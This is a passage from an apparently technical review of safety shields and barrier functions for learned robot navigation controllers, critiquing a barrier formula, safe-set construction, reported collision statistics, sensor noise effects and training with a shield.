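where $\sigma$ is a fixed distance based on the sensors' precision and $p_{\text{area}}$ is the centre of an unsafe region. As printed, this does the opposite of what it should. A robot 3 metres from the centre of the region would have to stay 9 metres away from every obstacle, while at the centre itself $\sigma$ would be enough. The formula for the gradient of $h$ treats $d_{\text{safe}}$ as a constant, so the program may have used a different rule.

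The safe set has a problem too, because it can include unsafe states. For each neighbourhood, Marzari and colleagues remove the unsafe regions, call the rest safe, and then combine the safe parts. Suppose the five-laser robot has walls in front and on its left, and its controller drives forward. This state is unsafe in the neighbourhood for "forward". If it also lies in a neighbourhood for "left", it counts as safe there because the controller does not turn left, so the combined set contains a state in which the robot drives into a wall. To avoid this, the program would have to remove every unsafe region from the combined set.

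#### Results in simulation and on a robot

Marzari and colleagues tested the barrier in simulation on a TurtleBot3 in a cluttered room and on a drone boat subject to drift and sensor noise. They trained controllers with plain PPO, with a small penalty for collisions, and with Lagrangian PPO at a cost limit of zero. Controllers from all three methods still collided at the end of training. With the barrier added, none collided in 100 test trajectories, and all reached the goal more often.

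They then put the three best Lagrangian controllers on a real TurtleBot3:

| | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 72.7% | 24.9% |
| With the barrier | 100% | 0% |

These figures are averages over ten trajectories. The true collision rate with the barrier could still be as high as 26% if there were only ten trajectories in total, or about 10% if there were ten for each controller. For the 100 simulated trajectories, the upper limit on that rate is about 3%. The later survey by Marzari and colleagues classes the guarantee as probabilistic, which is consistent with the method's reliance on samples from ε-ProVe.

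It is also unclear how much the unsafe regions contributed. The experiments compare controllers with and without the barrier, but they don't include a barrier that uses only the detected obstacles and a fixed distance. Such a barrier might have prevented many of the same collisions.

The higher success rate suggests that the regions had some effect. Controllers trained to avoid collisions sometimes got stuck, and some of the unsafe regions were places with no visible obstacle where the robot had almost stopped. A robot that stands still where $h$ is positive satisfies the condition, so the barrier does not move it. Where $h$ is negative, the robot has to move. In the example, a robot 0.25 metres from the obstacle would have to reverse at about 5.5 cm/s. Treating the places where controllers get stuck as unsafe could free the robot in the same way. Marzari and colleagues stress that the barrier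 adds no navigation skill, so the controller still has to find the goal from the new position.

### Missing hazards, noisy readings and unfamiliar states

A shield prevents only the failures that its properties describe and its sensors detect. Kim and colleagues observed collisions when their robot had too few laser beams, and Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their navigation requirements can miss an obstacle between two beams. For a hazard that the sensors do detect, such as a person who needs a wider berth than a wall, the engineer can add a box to the simple check at any time, but then has to repeat the realizability check because the new box may conflict with the old ones. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues point out that most existing shields are static, so an engineer cannot simply extend them while the robot is in use.

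Noise can put a state in the wrong box. Suppose the true front distance is 0.045 and the laser's error has a standard deviation of 0.005. In about 16% of steps, the reading will be above 0.05, and the shield will let the robot drive on. If the engineer raises the bound to 0.065, the shield misses a true distance of 0.05 or less in only about 0.1% of steps. But it also intervenes in more safe states and runs out of permitted actions more often. If all three properties use the wider interval, they conflict in about 1/3,600 of the state space, up from 1/8,000.

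Narrow boxes from collisions are much more sensitive to noise. Even if an engineer recentres such a box on the recorded state, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125 on each input would leave all 23 inputs inside their 0.05-wide intervals only about a third of the time. A shield built from these boxes would therefore miss most returns to the state of the original collision unless the engineer widened them first. In *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (Long, Qian and colleagues, 2020), a robot learns the shapes of obstacles from its distance readings, and the barrier function condition itself allows for errors in both the estimated distance and its gradient.

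Every intervention also changes where the robot goes next. A robot that would have hit the wall instead ends up right beside it, in a position that may have been rare in training. The controller's outputs there are unreliable, so the shield may have to intervene repeatedly. The replacement action can also be a poor choice. Training mostly shapes which action ranks first, so the action with the second-highest output may be one that the robot hardly ever took in that state during training.

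One remedy is to train the controller with the shield switched on, so that it learns what to do after an intervention. The review by Könighofer and colleagues covers several ways of combining shields with training. The training program has to record the action the robot carried out. Otherwise, if the controller chooses "forward" at a wall and the shield turns the robot left, the program credits "forward" with the reward for turning. The controller then learns to drive at walls, which makes any gap in the properties more dangerous. A small penalty for each intervention counteracts this, because the controller gets more reward if it avoids the forbidden action itself.
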